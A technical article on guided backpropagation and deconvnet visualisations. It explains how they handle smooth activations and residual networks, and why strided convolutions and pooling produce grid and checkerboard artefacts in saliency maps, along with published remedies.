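Many newer networks use a smooth function in place of the ReLU. Borgi's *Modern Activation Functions* describes SiLU as popular in efficient deep networks and GELU as standard in transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models. SiLU is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Both are close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, but dip below zero in between.

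Neither mask carries over neatly to functions such as GELU and SiLU. The forward mask depends on a ReLU being off for negative inputs, but GELU and SiLU are never completely off. Joshi and Guerzhoy note that their account of neurons as "activated" or "depressed" only makes sense if outputs are positive or zero.

With a smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU, the backward mask in guided backpropagation becomes ambiguous, because removing negative signals before multiplying by the derivative gives a different picture from removing them afterwards. The order doesn't matter at a ReLU, where the derivative is 0 or 1. But at x = −2, GELU and SiLU both have a derivative of about −0.09, because their curves are falling there. Removing negative signals before the multiplication turns a returning signal of −1 into 0, while removing them afterwards turns it into about 0.09. A returning signal of 1 becomes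 about −0.09 with the first method and 0 with the second.

Most software avoids the choice by changing only the ReLUs and leaving all other layers with their normal derivatives. Captum, Meta's library for explaining PyTorch models, searches the network for ReLU modules and attaches the new rule to each one. For guided backpropagation, it takes the signal after PyTorch has applied the ordinary derivative and sets negative values to zero. For the deconvnet, it does the same to the signal from before the derivative. If a network uses only GELU or SiLU, Captum finds nothing to change and returns the plain gradient as the guided backpropagation result. It raises no error and still gives its usual warning that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations.

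The same thing can happen in a network that does use ReLUs. In PyTorch, programmers can write a ReLU as a module or as a plain function call, but Captum can only modify modules. Captum's *FAQ* states that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet do not work properly with the function version. They also do not work on models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler, because those models do not support the necessary hooks.

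MONAI, a library for medical imaging, searches for modules with "relu" in their name and temporarily replaces them with a version that applies both masks. A ReLU with a different name would keep its ordinary derivative. Olympus, another PyTorch library, lets the user specify the type of activation, with ReLU as the default, but it remains unclear what a backward mask should mean for a smooth function. Users can check the result by also computing the plain gradient. If the two pictures are identical in every pixel, the software has probably not changed any ReLU.

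### Residual networks

A residual network consists of blocks that add their input to their output. In the usual form, a block with input u computes

ReLU(u + F(u)),

where F contains a few convolutions with ReLUs between them. The direct route from u to the sum is called a skip connection. The rules need no extension for this design, because addition has a simple derivative: on the way back, the signal goes unchanged to both routes, and the two results add up where the routes meet at u. As Facebook's documentation makes clear, guided backpropagation changes only the ReLUs, so it leaves the additions alone.

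The masks inside F affect only the part of the signal that travels through F. Suppose a signal of 1 passes the ReLU at the end of a block. The skip connection delivers this 1 to u. If F contributes −0.4, the sum is 0.6 and continues to the previous block. If F contributes −1.5, the sum is −0.5, and the ReLU at the end of the previous block removes it. Some residual networks have no ReLU after the addition, so a signal can travel down their skip connections past many blocks without being masked, and the picture may resemble the plain gradient more closely.

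Captum can start from a neuron in the middle of a network as well as from a class score, but programmers often use a single ReLU module in several places within a residual block. The result then generally refers to the last time the network ran that module, according to Captum's documentation, so a user who wants the neuron after the first convolution might get one after the addition.

### Current uses

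Guided backpropagation is still used, including on data other than photographs. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network for a heart condition in which an extra electrical pathway connects the atria and the ventricles. Surgeons can destroy the pathway with a catheter, but they need to know where it is. The network's task was to identify which of 24 heart regions contained the pathway, using a standard twelve-lead electrocardiogram, which records the heart's voltage.

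The researchers treated each recording as an image, 200 time steps high and 12 leads wide. Their network had three convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, so the original rule applies unchanged. The network located 95.03% of the test cases correctly. Guided backpropagation highlighted specific leads and short stretches of time, mostly in the QRS complex and the delta wave. The QRS complex is the large spike that marks the contraction of the ventricles, and the delta wave is a slurred start to this spike that is typical of the condition. Grad-CAM, a method based on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, highlighted similar times but across many leads.

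The agreement with medical knowledge is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had cut the recordings down to the part that contains the QRS complex, so almost any picture would have highlighted it. The ranking of leads is more informative. Ragonesi and colleagues regard guided backpropagation alone as not specific to a class, so they ranked the leads using the guided backpropagation picture multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. Lead V2 ranked highest, which agrees with an earlier study of the same simulated data that had not used a neural network's pictures. However, all 8,842 recordings came from a computer model of one healthy person's heart, and Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that V2 may stand out partly because of that heart's position in the chest and the placement of the electrodes.

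Joshi and Guerzhoy used guided backpropagation to look for the causes of errors in a network that determines which way up a photograph should be. The network was right for 98.5% of the images in a standard collection of scenes. When it correctly oriented an indoor photograph, the visualisation showed the outline of a light fixture. When it left another photograph upside down, the visualisation showed the outline of a wine glass, which suggests that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture. They call such interpretations "necessarily speculative". This one could be tested by covering the glass and running the network again, or by putting the same glass into other photographs to see whether they also come out upside down.

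## Why strided operations leave a grid

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass only at the ReLUs. At the convolutions they follow the same rule as the gradient, so any unevenness in that rule affects all three kinds of picture. When a convolution has a stride above 1, some pixels receive more contributions than others. In the five-pixel example with a stride of 2, pixel 3 received two contributions and every other pixel received one. Over a whole image this pattern repeats at regular intervals and produces the grid.

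### A constant signal through a strided convolution

Number the pixels in a row from 0, and let the filter have M weights, w(0) to w(M − 1). With stride S, output q uses the M pixels that start at pixel Sq, so pixel p meets weight w(m) only if p = Sq + m for some output q. If g(q) is the signal returning to output q, the pixel receives

R(p) = Σ g(q) · w(p − Sq),

where the sum runs over all outputs whose filter covers the pixel. When q goes up by 1, the index of the weight goes down by S. A pixel therefore receives only weights whose index leaves the same remainder as p on division by S. With a stride of 2, even pixels receive w(0), w(2), w(4) and so on, and odd pixels receive w(1), w(3), w(5) and so on.

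Now suppose the returning signal has the same value c at every output. Away from the edges of the image, this gives

R(p) = c · (the sum of all w(m) for which m and p leave the same remainder).

There are S of these partial sums, one for each remainder, and neighbouring pixels cycle through them in order. A constant signal therefore becomes a pattern that repeats every S pixels, unless all the partial sums are equal. In two dimensions, there are S² partial sums, one for each pair of row and column remainders.

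With the same filter, (1, 2, −1), and a stride of 1, a constant signal of 1 gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 at every pixel. With a stride of 2, the same signal gives 1 − 1 = 0 at the even pixels and 2 at the odd pixels. The resulting pattern, 0, 2, 0, 2, comes from the stride rather than from anything in a photograph.

Engineers who design filters for changing a signal's sampling rate have known the condition since at least the 1990s. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, applied it to neural networks, including the gradients of strided convolutions. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, tested it on a small classifier with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 2. When they sent a constant signal back through the second convolution, the result was a checkerboard.

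Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, describes the same operation in two steps. The backward pass inserts S − 1 zeros between neighbouring values of the returning signal, then convolves the result with a stride of 1. With S = 2, a constant signal of 1s becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is a constant ½ plus an alternating +½, −½. The convolution multiplies the constant part by w(0) + w(1) + w(2) + … and the alternating part by w(0) − w(1) + w(2) − …. The alternating part disappears only if the even-indexed and odd-indexed weights have the same sum, which is the same condition as before.

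In practice, the returning signal is never exactly constant. If it changes slowly from one neuron to the next, each small area of the picture behaves as in the constant case, and the grid becomes stronger or weaker with the signal. If only one neuron sends a signal, the picture is a single copy of the filter, with no grid, because a grid needs several neighbouring neurons to send signals at once.

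The backward mask probably makes the grid stronger. In the plain gradient, both positive and negative signals reach the first convolution, and they can average to nearly zero over a small area. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation remove the negative signals at the ReLU just above, so the average is positive wherever any signal is left, and the stride turns this average into a grid. This follows from the rules, but the size of the effect in a trained network would have to be measured.

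### Counting the contributions

If all the weights in a filter are equal, each partial sum is proportional to the number of weights in it, so these counts give a rough first estimate of how uneven a layer is.

| Filter and stride | Where it occurs | Weights per pixel along one axis | Weights per pixel in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | Layers that shrink the maps in residual networks | 2 or 1 | 4, 2 or 1 |
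| 11 × 11, stride 4 | First layer of AlexNet | 3 or 2 | 9, 6 or 4 |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | First layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network | 4 or 3 | 16, 12 or 9 |
| 1 × 1, stride 2 | Some skip connections in residual networks | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| 4 × 4, stride 2 | Some image generators | 2 | 4 |

For AlexNet, the weights along one axis have the indices 0 to 10. Dividing the indices by 4 leaves remainder 0 for 0, 4 and 8, remainder 1 for 1, 5 and 9, and remainder 2 for 2, 6 and 10, but remainder 3 only for 3 and 7. In every block of 4 × 4 pixels, nine pixels therefore receive nine weights each, six pixels receive six each, and one pixel receives four.

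In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) give the general rule that the overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. They also point out that the unevenness along the two axes multiplies. For a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2, a factor of two along each axis becomes a factor of four between the most and least covered pixels. The factor is 2.25 for AlexNet's first layer and about 1.8 for a 7 × 7 filter with a stride of 2. The overlap is more even for wide filters because one weight more or less makes less difference.

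The 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case, because it uses only one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and the other three receive nothing in the backward pass. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) describes this for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 and reports that it adds noise to images reconstructed from the network's gradients. In these networks, though, the 1 × 1 convolution is on the skip connection, and a 3 × 3 convolution with the same stride runs beside it. With the usual padding, the one pixel that the skip connection reaches is also the one that receives a single weight from the 3 × 3 filter. Together, the two convolutions give the four pixels 2, 2, 2 and 4 weights, so none is left empty.

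The picture can still be uneven when every pixel receives the same number of weights. With a filter width of 4 and a stride of 2, every pixel receives two weights along each axis. But if the weights are (1, 2, 0, 1), the even pixels receive 1 + 0 = 1 and the odd pixels receive 2 + 1 = 3. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a two-dimensional example: a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of 2, three weights of 1 and one of −1. Each pixel receives exactly one weight, but a constant signal of 1 gives −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three.

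A filter with uneven counts can still keep a constant signal constant. With a stride of 2, the filter (1, 2, 1) does this because both its partial sums are 2. In one dimension, a filter keeps a constant signal constant at stride S exactly when it is a run of S equal weights convolved with some other filter. For example, (1, 2, 1) is (1, 1) convolved with (1, 1).

Training may not find such filters by itself. With a stride of 2, the nine weights in a 3 × 3 slice of a filter form four partial sums. A flat response requires these sums to be equal, which means satisfying three equations, and AlexNet's first layer would need to satisfy fifteen for each slice. Odena and colleagues argue that such restrictions limit what the filters can do, and that networks trained to generate images have difficulty satisfying them even though their training penalises uneven images. Training puts even less pressure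 on a classifier to satisfy them, because it rewards correct labels regardless of how a backward picture looks.

The weights of the edge detector (1, −1) sum to zero, so with a stride of 1 a constant returning signal cancels completely. With a stride of 2, one pixel receives 1 and the next receives −1, with nothing to cancel them. To avoid this, an edge detector would have to balance its positive and negative weights separately within each group of positions that leave the same remainder when divided by the stride.

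### The patches of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then mix information between the patches. The first step is a convolution whose filter width M equals its stride S. For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, both are 16.

Each pixel then receives exactly one weight from each filter, determined by the pixel's position within the patch. The 256 partial sums are therefore the filter's 256 weights, which are all equal only if the filter is flat. A network with only flat filters could detect only the average colour of each patch, so a useful vision transformer cannot meet the condition in its first layer. Neighbouring patches that send back the same signal receive identical tiles. If their signals differ, the picture can jump at the border between them, because no filter covers both sides.

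*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports such grids in gradient-based pictures of vision transformers and attributes them to the patches and to the way attention routes the signal between patches. It also notes that the patterns change little from one image to another, which limits their value for explaining a particular prediction. The arithmetic above accounts only for the part of the grid that comes from the patches. Attention can add to the grid by sending much more signal to some patches than to their neighbours, which would make whole squares brighter or darker.

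### Dots from max-pooling

Max-pooling also has a stride, but it has no fixed weights, so the partial sums do not apply to it. Each window sends its signal to a single position, and the photograph determines which. In the 4 × 4 feature map used to explain the deconvnet, a constant returning signal of 1 would put a 1 at each of the four switches and a 0 at the other twelve positions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
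|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One position in each 2 × 2 window receives the signal, as with a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2. The convolution would always pick the same corner of the window, but here the position changes from window to window, so the dots are irregularly placed within a regular grid.

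Zeiler and Fergus's network uses 3 × 3 max-pooling windows with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap. Away from the edges, each position belongs to one, two or four windows. If the maximum is equally likely to be anywhere in a window, these positions receive on average 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of a constant signal. These averages have the same proportions as the counts for a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2. Overlapping max-pooling can therefore also add a faint regular grid, which would be clearer in an average over many photographs than in one picture.

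Odena and colleagues saw both kinds of pattern in images made from gradients, checkerboards and a less organised pattern of fine detail that they believe comes from max-pooling. Sugawara and colleagues treat the noise from max-pooling as a separate problem, which their condition does not address. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), the work behind FORGrad, a method that filters gradients, traced the fine noise mainly to max-pooling and striding together. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites the same work but mentions only pooling. Whether pooling or striding matters more probably depends on the network, since some networks shrink their maps almost entirely by pooling and others almost entirely by strided convolutions.

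The dots rarely reach the pixels as dots, because any convolution below the pooling layer replaces each one with a copy of the convolution's filter. If the copies are wide enough to overlap, they fill the gaps between the dots.

### Checkerboards in generated images

Odena and colleagues mainly studied pictures made by image-generating networks. These networks often start from a small array of numbers and enlarge it to image size with transposed convolutions. Many of the resulting images showed a checkerboard, especially in areas of strong colour. The arithmetic is the same as for the grid in neuron visualisations, but here the transposed convolution is part of the forward pass, so the checkerboard is in the network's actual output.

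A generator learns its weights for producing images, so a visible checkerboard can count against it in training, whereas a classifier learns its weights for the forward pass, not for the backward pass that produces pictures of neurons. A generator also adds a constant to the output of each layer, which can supply an average colour evenly. Odena and colleagues use this to explain why the checkerboard is worst in strong colours, where the transposed convolution has to contribute the most. Their explanation does not apply to pictures of neurons, because a backward pass adds no constants.

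"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" reports that generators with random weights produced the checkerboard before any training, which is evidence that the transposed convolution itself is responsible. Generators that used ordinary enlargement followed by a convolution instead did not produce it before or after training. When only the last layer was a transposed convolution, the pattern repeated every two pixels. When the last two layers were, patterns repeated every two and every four pixels. A backward pass through several strided layers should also combine patterns in this way. For example, a layer with a stride of 2 above AlexNet's first convolution should add a pattern that repeats every eight pixels.

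Odena and colleagues also give DeepDream, a program that changes an image step by step to increase a network's activity, as one example of the problem in gradients. Severe artefacts built up when they kept the image in a fixed position. Moving it slightly before each step weakened the artefacts, because the grid fell on different pixels each time and partly cancelled out.

Generative adversarial networks are another example. In these, a generator learns from the gradients of a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong patterns that repeated every two pixels in the generated images. With a stride of 1, the patterns were very mild. So the grid in a gradient is strong enough to affect what another network learns.

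"Artefact" may not be the right word for the grid in a plain gradient saliency map, because the derivative really is larger at some pixels than at their neighbours. With a 1 × 1 filter and a stride of 2, three pixels in four have no effect on the layer's output. Odena and colleagues describe the differences in the gradient between neighbours as basically arbitrary, which seems right, since moving the photograph by one pixel would give the larger gradients to other pixels in it. The grid is therefore an accurate measurement of the network, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what in the photograph excited a neuron. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce values that are not derivatives, so their grids may not even be accurate.

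### The second layer of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus had encountered a similar problem three years earlier, when aliasing artefacts led them to redesign AlexNet's first layer. They attributed the artefacts to that layer's stride of 4. They also found that its filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between.

Aliasing and the grid both come from the same stride, and Zeiler and Fergus do not separate them, but they are not quite the same. Aliasing makes a fine pattern look like a coarser one when it is sampled too coarsely. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled every 4 pixels, appear to repeat every 20. Aliasing happens in the forward pass and loses information. The grid arises in the backward pass, even if the forward pass has lost nothing that matters.

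Besides halving the first layer's stride, they reduced its filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and gave the second convolution a stride of 2. By the end of the second convolution, both the new network and AlexNet have shrunk the image by a factor of 8. AlexNet does this with strides of 4 in the first convolution, 2 in the pooling after it and 1 in the second convolution, while the new network uses a stride of 2 in all three. The redesign therefore only moves part of the shrinking to a later layer.

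The new pictures for the second layer looked cleaner and showed no visible aliasing. According to the partial sums, the grid from the first layer should be weaker but still present. It now repeats every 2 pixels instead of every 4, which makes it harder to see, and the ratio of coverage between the most and least covered pixels falls from 2.25 to about 1.8.

The network also became more accurate:

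| Error on the ImageNet validation photographs | Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | Their redesigned network |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess wrong | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Correct class not among the five best guesses | 18.1% | 16.5% |

This is a good example of a visualisation that led to a better network, and Zeiler and Fergus present it as one. It is weaker evidence that the artefacts themselves were harmful. The smaller stride also makes the first layer compute about four times as many values per feature map, which could improve accuracy on its own. The new network also has full connections in its third to fifth layers, where AlexNet had sparse ones because its designers had split it across two graphics processors. The comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

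### Why the grid is most visible for lower layers

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, made guided backpropagation pictures for several networks, including VGG-F, which, like AlexNet, starts with 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4. They report a grid in the pictures for lower layers, with examples from layers 2 and 8 of 21, counting ReLUs, normalisation and pooling as layers. Layer 2 is the ReLU after the first convolution, and layer 8 is the second pooling layer. They attribute the grid to operations with a stride above 1. When they ran the backward pass with a stride of 1 and resampled the signal to fit, the grid faded. This supports the attribution, but it does not explain why the grid should be less visible for higher layers.

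One possible explanation is that contributions overlap more in higher layers. This is reasoning from the sizes of the layers, not an experimental result. The formula for the receptive field gives these values for AlexNet:

| Layer | Width of receptive field (pixels) | Spacing between neurons (pixels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 11 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Second convolution | 51 | 8 | 6.4 |
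| Second pooling | 67 | 16 | 4.2 |
| Fifth convolution | 163 | 16 | 10.2 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 32 | 6.1 |

The ratio of receptive field width to the spacing between neurons is roughly the number of neurons along one axis that can send a signal to the same pixel. This number is 3 or 2 at the first convolution, depending on the pixel, and 11 or 10 at the fifth, where one neuron more or less should hardly matter. In two dimensions, the best-connected pixels can receive signals from 2.25 times as many neurons as the worst-connected ones at the first convolution, but only 1.21 times as many at the fifth. The ratio is clearly higher in the upper half of the network, although it does not rise steadily, because every pooling layer doubles the spacing.

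A serious objection to this is that every backward pass ends in the same first layer, with the same stride, wherever it started. If a constant signal reaches that layer, it produces the same partial sums.

A small example shows that the objection is right. Take two one-dimensional convolutions whose filters are both (1, 1, 1), the lower one with a stride of 2 and the upper one with a stride of 1. A constant 1 sent back from the upper layer becomes 3 at every neuron of the lower layer, and the pixels then receive 6, 3, 6, 3. The picture therefore varies by a factor of 2, as it would with the lower layer alone. Counting neurons gives a different answer. A neuron in the upper layer has a receptive field of 7 pixels, and its neighbours are 2 pixels away, so the ratio is 3.5 and each pixel is connected to 4 or 3 neurons, which would imply a factor of only 4/3. This is wrong because some neurons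 are connected to a pixel by several routes, and the strided layer gives some pixels twice as many routes as others.

Greater overlap therefore cannot remove the grid by itself. If the grid is weaker for higher layers, the signal that reaches the first convolution must be different for those layers. It might differ for at least three reasons.

Oramas and colleagues start from a whole feature map rather than a single neuron. A filter in the first layer may respond over a large, uniform area such as a sky, so the starting signal is already nearly constant there. Feature maps in higher layers tend to be active in fewer places, and the masks and switches on the way down break up the signal further. The signal reaching the first convolution is then closer to scattered values than to a constant.

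A picture that starts at the first convolution also uses only one filter, with one set of partial sums, while a picture that starts higher up uses many of the first layer's filters at once. Each filter has its own repeating pattern, and a pixel that is bright in one pattern may be dark in another, so the patterns partly cancel. The filters' contributions are more likely to reinforce each other along the edges of objects, so the edges would stand out more against the grid. Some of the grid remains because pixels covered by more weights still tend to receive larger values, positive or negative.

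Convolutions with a stride of 1 can smooth out a grid produced by a strided layer above them. If the pattern 1, 3, 1, 3 passes through the filter (1, 1), every pixel receives 4 and the grid disappears. With the filter (1, 1, 1), the result is 5, 7, 5, 7, and the grid is weaker. Odena and colleagues observed this smoothing in generators, although some artefacts remained. The smoothing happens only when there are other convolutions below the strided layer, so it cannot weaken a grid produced by the first layer of AlexNet or VGG-F.

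Herdt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from experiments with ResNet-34 and DeepLift, a method related to the gradient. They always started the backward pass at the network's output but stopped it at different depths. The pictures at the hidden layers had a strong checkerboard, so starting high up is not enough to prevent a grid directly below a strided layer. But the pictures at the pixels looked smooth. The last layer on the way down to the pixels was a 7 × 7 convolution with a stride of 2, which spreads the signal far more evenly than the 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 strided convolutions above the hidden layers.

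This suggests that the shape of the last strided layer matters as much as the layer where the signal starts. VGG-F's first layer has the more uneven combination of 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4. The most likely explanation for its pictures is that signals from higher layers reach that layer scattered over many positions and filters. One could check this by measuring how much of each picture repeats every four pixels with the real returning signals, and then with constant ones.

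The picture of a single neuron in the first convolution has no grid, because it is one copy of the neuron's filter. The grid can appear from the second convolution upwards, where one neuron sends signals back to many neighbouring positions in the first. Zeiler and Fergus, who started from single activations, noticed the problem in AlexNet's second convolution.

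## Removing the grid, and what removal changes

The grid arises on the way back through the network, so one can remove it without retraining anything. Oramas and colleagues leave the forward pass and the weights as they are and set the stride to 1 in the backward pass only. A pass with a stride of 1 needs a larger array than the strided layer sends back. They therefore first enlarge the returning signal to the size the feature map would have had if the forward pass had also used a stride of 1. For an input of width A, padding O and a filter of width M, that size is

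A + 2O − M + 1.

They enlarge the signal by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which fills each new position with a copy of the closest old value. They chose it for its speed.

Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the first convolution has 11 × 11 filters, a stride of 4 and no padding. Along one axis, the sizes are:

| Step | Calculation | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass with stride 4 | ⌊(224 − 11) / 4⌋ + 1 | 54 |
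| Returning signal after enlargement | 224 + 0 − 11 + 1 | 214 |
| Transposed convolution with stride 1 | 214 + 11 − 1 | 224 |

In the enlarged signal, 52 of the 54 values appear four times and the other two appear three times.

### Why enlarging works, and what it leaves behind

A constant signal is still constant after the enlargement. With a stride of 1, every pixel at least ten pixels from the edge receives all 11 weights along each axis, or all 121 in two dimensions, so the inner 204 × 204 pixels have the same value. With the filter (1, 2, −1) and a stride of 2, a constant signal of 1 gave 0, 2, 0, 2. After enlargement, with a stride of 1, it gives 2 everywhere except near the ends.

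Copying each value S times has the same effect as keeping the strided backward pass and convolving its filter with a run of S ones. For the filter (1, 2, −1) and a stride of 2, the result is (1, 3, 1, −1). Its even-indexed weights sum to 2, and so do its odd-indexed weights. Any filter built this way meets the condition for a flat response, so the remedy works whatever weights the network has learned.

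Real signals are not constant, so some blockiness can remain. If one neuron sends back 1 and its neighbour sends back 3, the enlarged signal is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. The edge detector (1, −1) turns this into 0 inside each block and 2 at the border between them. The picture can therefore show faint lines four pixels apart wherever the signal changes. Linear interpolation would spread each jump over several pixels. Oramas and colleagues write in one place that the grid "will disappear", but their claim elsewhere that the method attenuates it is safer.

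The enlargement also blurs the picture slightly. For a single first-layer neuron, the ordinary backward pass gives a copy of the filter, 11 pixels wide. The enlarged signal usually gives a smeared copy 14 pixels wide, although only 11 of those pixels can affect the neuron. Max-pooling is a further problem. The forward pass records one switch for each strided window, but a backward pass with a stride of 1 would also need switches for windows that the network never evaluated.

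To check whether the new pictures still mark the relevant regions, Oramas and colleagues covered parts of the photograph with patches, placing more where the picture was brighter, until they had hidden the 30% that was most relevant according to the picture. The network's confidence differed by 2% on average from the same test with ordinary guided backpropagation, so the two kinds of picture mark regions of about equal importance. But a patch several pixels wide covers bright and dark parts of the grid together, so the test could barely detect whether the pixels under the bright parts matter more.

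### Averaging shifted gradients, or training a substitute layer

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues address the grid in the hidden layers of residual networks. They demonstrate the problem with a constant signal and a 2 × 2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1.

Their simplest remedy, the backward hook, averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis. Every pixel in the demonstration then receives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = ½, which removes the pattern. For a stride of 2, this gives the same result as the method of Oramas and colleagues, divided by four, except at the edges, where pixels shifted off one side reappear on the other.

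The forward hook runs each strided convolution on four shifted inputs and passes on the mean of the outputs. This changes the network itself, so one can measure how much accuracy it loses.

Herdt and colleagues also trained a substitute, the bilinear surrogate. It replaces each strided convolution with two 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 1 and, between them, a bilinear reduction that computes each new value from several neighbours. They trained only the new convolutions, for ten epochs, to reproduce the output of the original layer. They left the first strided convolution unchanged in all three methods, because they computed their maps at deeper layers and then enlarged them to image size.

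They tested the methods on networks for ImageNet, for tumour detection in microscope images from the Camelyon16 collection, and for their own images of stained tissue. They measured noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For faithfulness, they used two tests that track the network's probability for the correct class. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those that have the highest values in the map, so a low score is good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blurred photograph, so a high score is good.

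| Compared with the original | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-34 (73.29%) | 73.12% | unchanged | 53.25% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (76.15%) | 76.05% | unchanged | 73.00% |
| Total variation of gradient maps | 12.6% lower | 19.5% lower | 21.8% lower |
| Insertion score | 2.14% higher | 0.84% higher | 7.02% lower |
| Deletion score | 11.8% higher | 16.2% higher | 44.2% higher |

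The last two rows are averages over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, for maps made with DeepLift. The surrogate is the most convincing of the three methods, because its smooth maps are exact explanations of a network that works almost as well as the original. In the tissue images, its maps showed individual cell nuclei that the checkerboard had obscured. Total variation alone is a poor measure of a map's quality, since a map without any detail would have the lowest value.

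All three methods made the deletion score worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the surrogate scores worse because it uses the pixels more evenly than the original network, where strided convolutions may make some pixels count more than others. If so, the original can lose its prediction after fewer pixels are removed.

### Filtering out fine detail

One can also leave the backward pass alone and filter the gradient it produces. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, and a low-pass filter keeps only the coarse ones. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, introduce a filter of this kind called FORGrad. They chose the cut-off frequency separately for each network and method, taking the value with the highest faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, and then tested it on 1,280 others. They define faithfulness as the insertion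 score minus the deletion score. For ResNet-50 they report:

| Method | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad (mean gradient over noisy copies of the photograph) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over such copies) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Guided backpropagation gained less than the plain gradient, but it started from a higher score. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of removing the grid. In one example from Muzellec and colleagues, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which removes every pattern finer than about 22 pixels from a 224-pixel image. A grid that repeats every four pixels has 56 cycles per image, so a much milder filter would have removed it. The filter also removed a wide range of coarser detail, which may explain much of the improvement.

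A notch filter removes only selected frequencies. *Mi-Ripple* (2026), which is about restoring images that AI tools have edited repeatedly, calls it a classical treatment for periodic noise. It would suit the grid well, because the grid's frequencies can be worked out in advance from the network's strides. With a constant signal and a stride of 4, the grid contains only waves that repeat every four or every two pixels along an axis. When the signal varies, the grid spreads to neighbouring frequencies, so the notch needs some width. *Mi-Ripple* also points out that the source of a regular pattern cannot be determined from a spectrum alone. If the photograph shows a wire mesh with a spacing of four pixels, the filter could remove the mesh from the picture too.

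According to Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, the noise SmoothGrad adds to the photograph acts as a low-pass filter. The frequencies in their analysis describe how the output varies with the value of a pixel, not how the picture varies from one pixel to the next. The noise also doesn't move the photograph, so the grid falls on the same pixels for every noisy copy and need not average out. Mehrpanah and colleagues also warn that a map restricted to one band of frequencies can mislead, and that another setting can produce a map that contradicts it. This caution applies to spatial filters as well.

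Shu gives the grid as one reason for correcting the returning signal, but the correction acts on the signal's scale. At several points on the way back, it subtracts each returning map's mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned factor and offset. This changes all differences within a map by the same factor, so an existing grid keeps its shape. Subtracting the mean could still weaken the grid that the constant part of the signal would otherwise produce at the next strided layer, unless the learned offset puts a constant back.

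### Networks that blur before they subsample

A network can also avoid the problem by design. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) treats a strided operation as two steps. The layer computes an output at every position, then keeps only every second one. Zhang inserts a small blur between them, with weights such as (1, 2, 1) or (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) along each axis. This is anti-aliasing, the standard precaution in signal processing before sampling a signal more coarsely.

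Zhang wanted to make networks less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one position changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur (1, 2, 1), scaled so its weights sum to 1, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

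The same blur also evens out the backward pass. The filters (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) both meet the condition for a flat response. In the second, for example, the even-indexed and odd-indexed weights each sum to 8. A constant signal therefore stays constant as it passes back through the blur, and the convolution below has a stride of 1. The blur helps less at a max-pooling layer. It removes the unevenness caused by the stride, but each window still sends its whole signal to one position, and several overlapping windows may send theirs to the same one.

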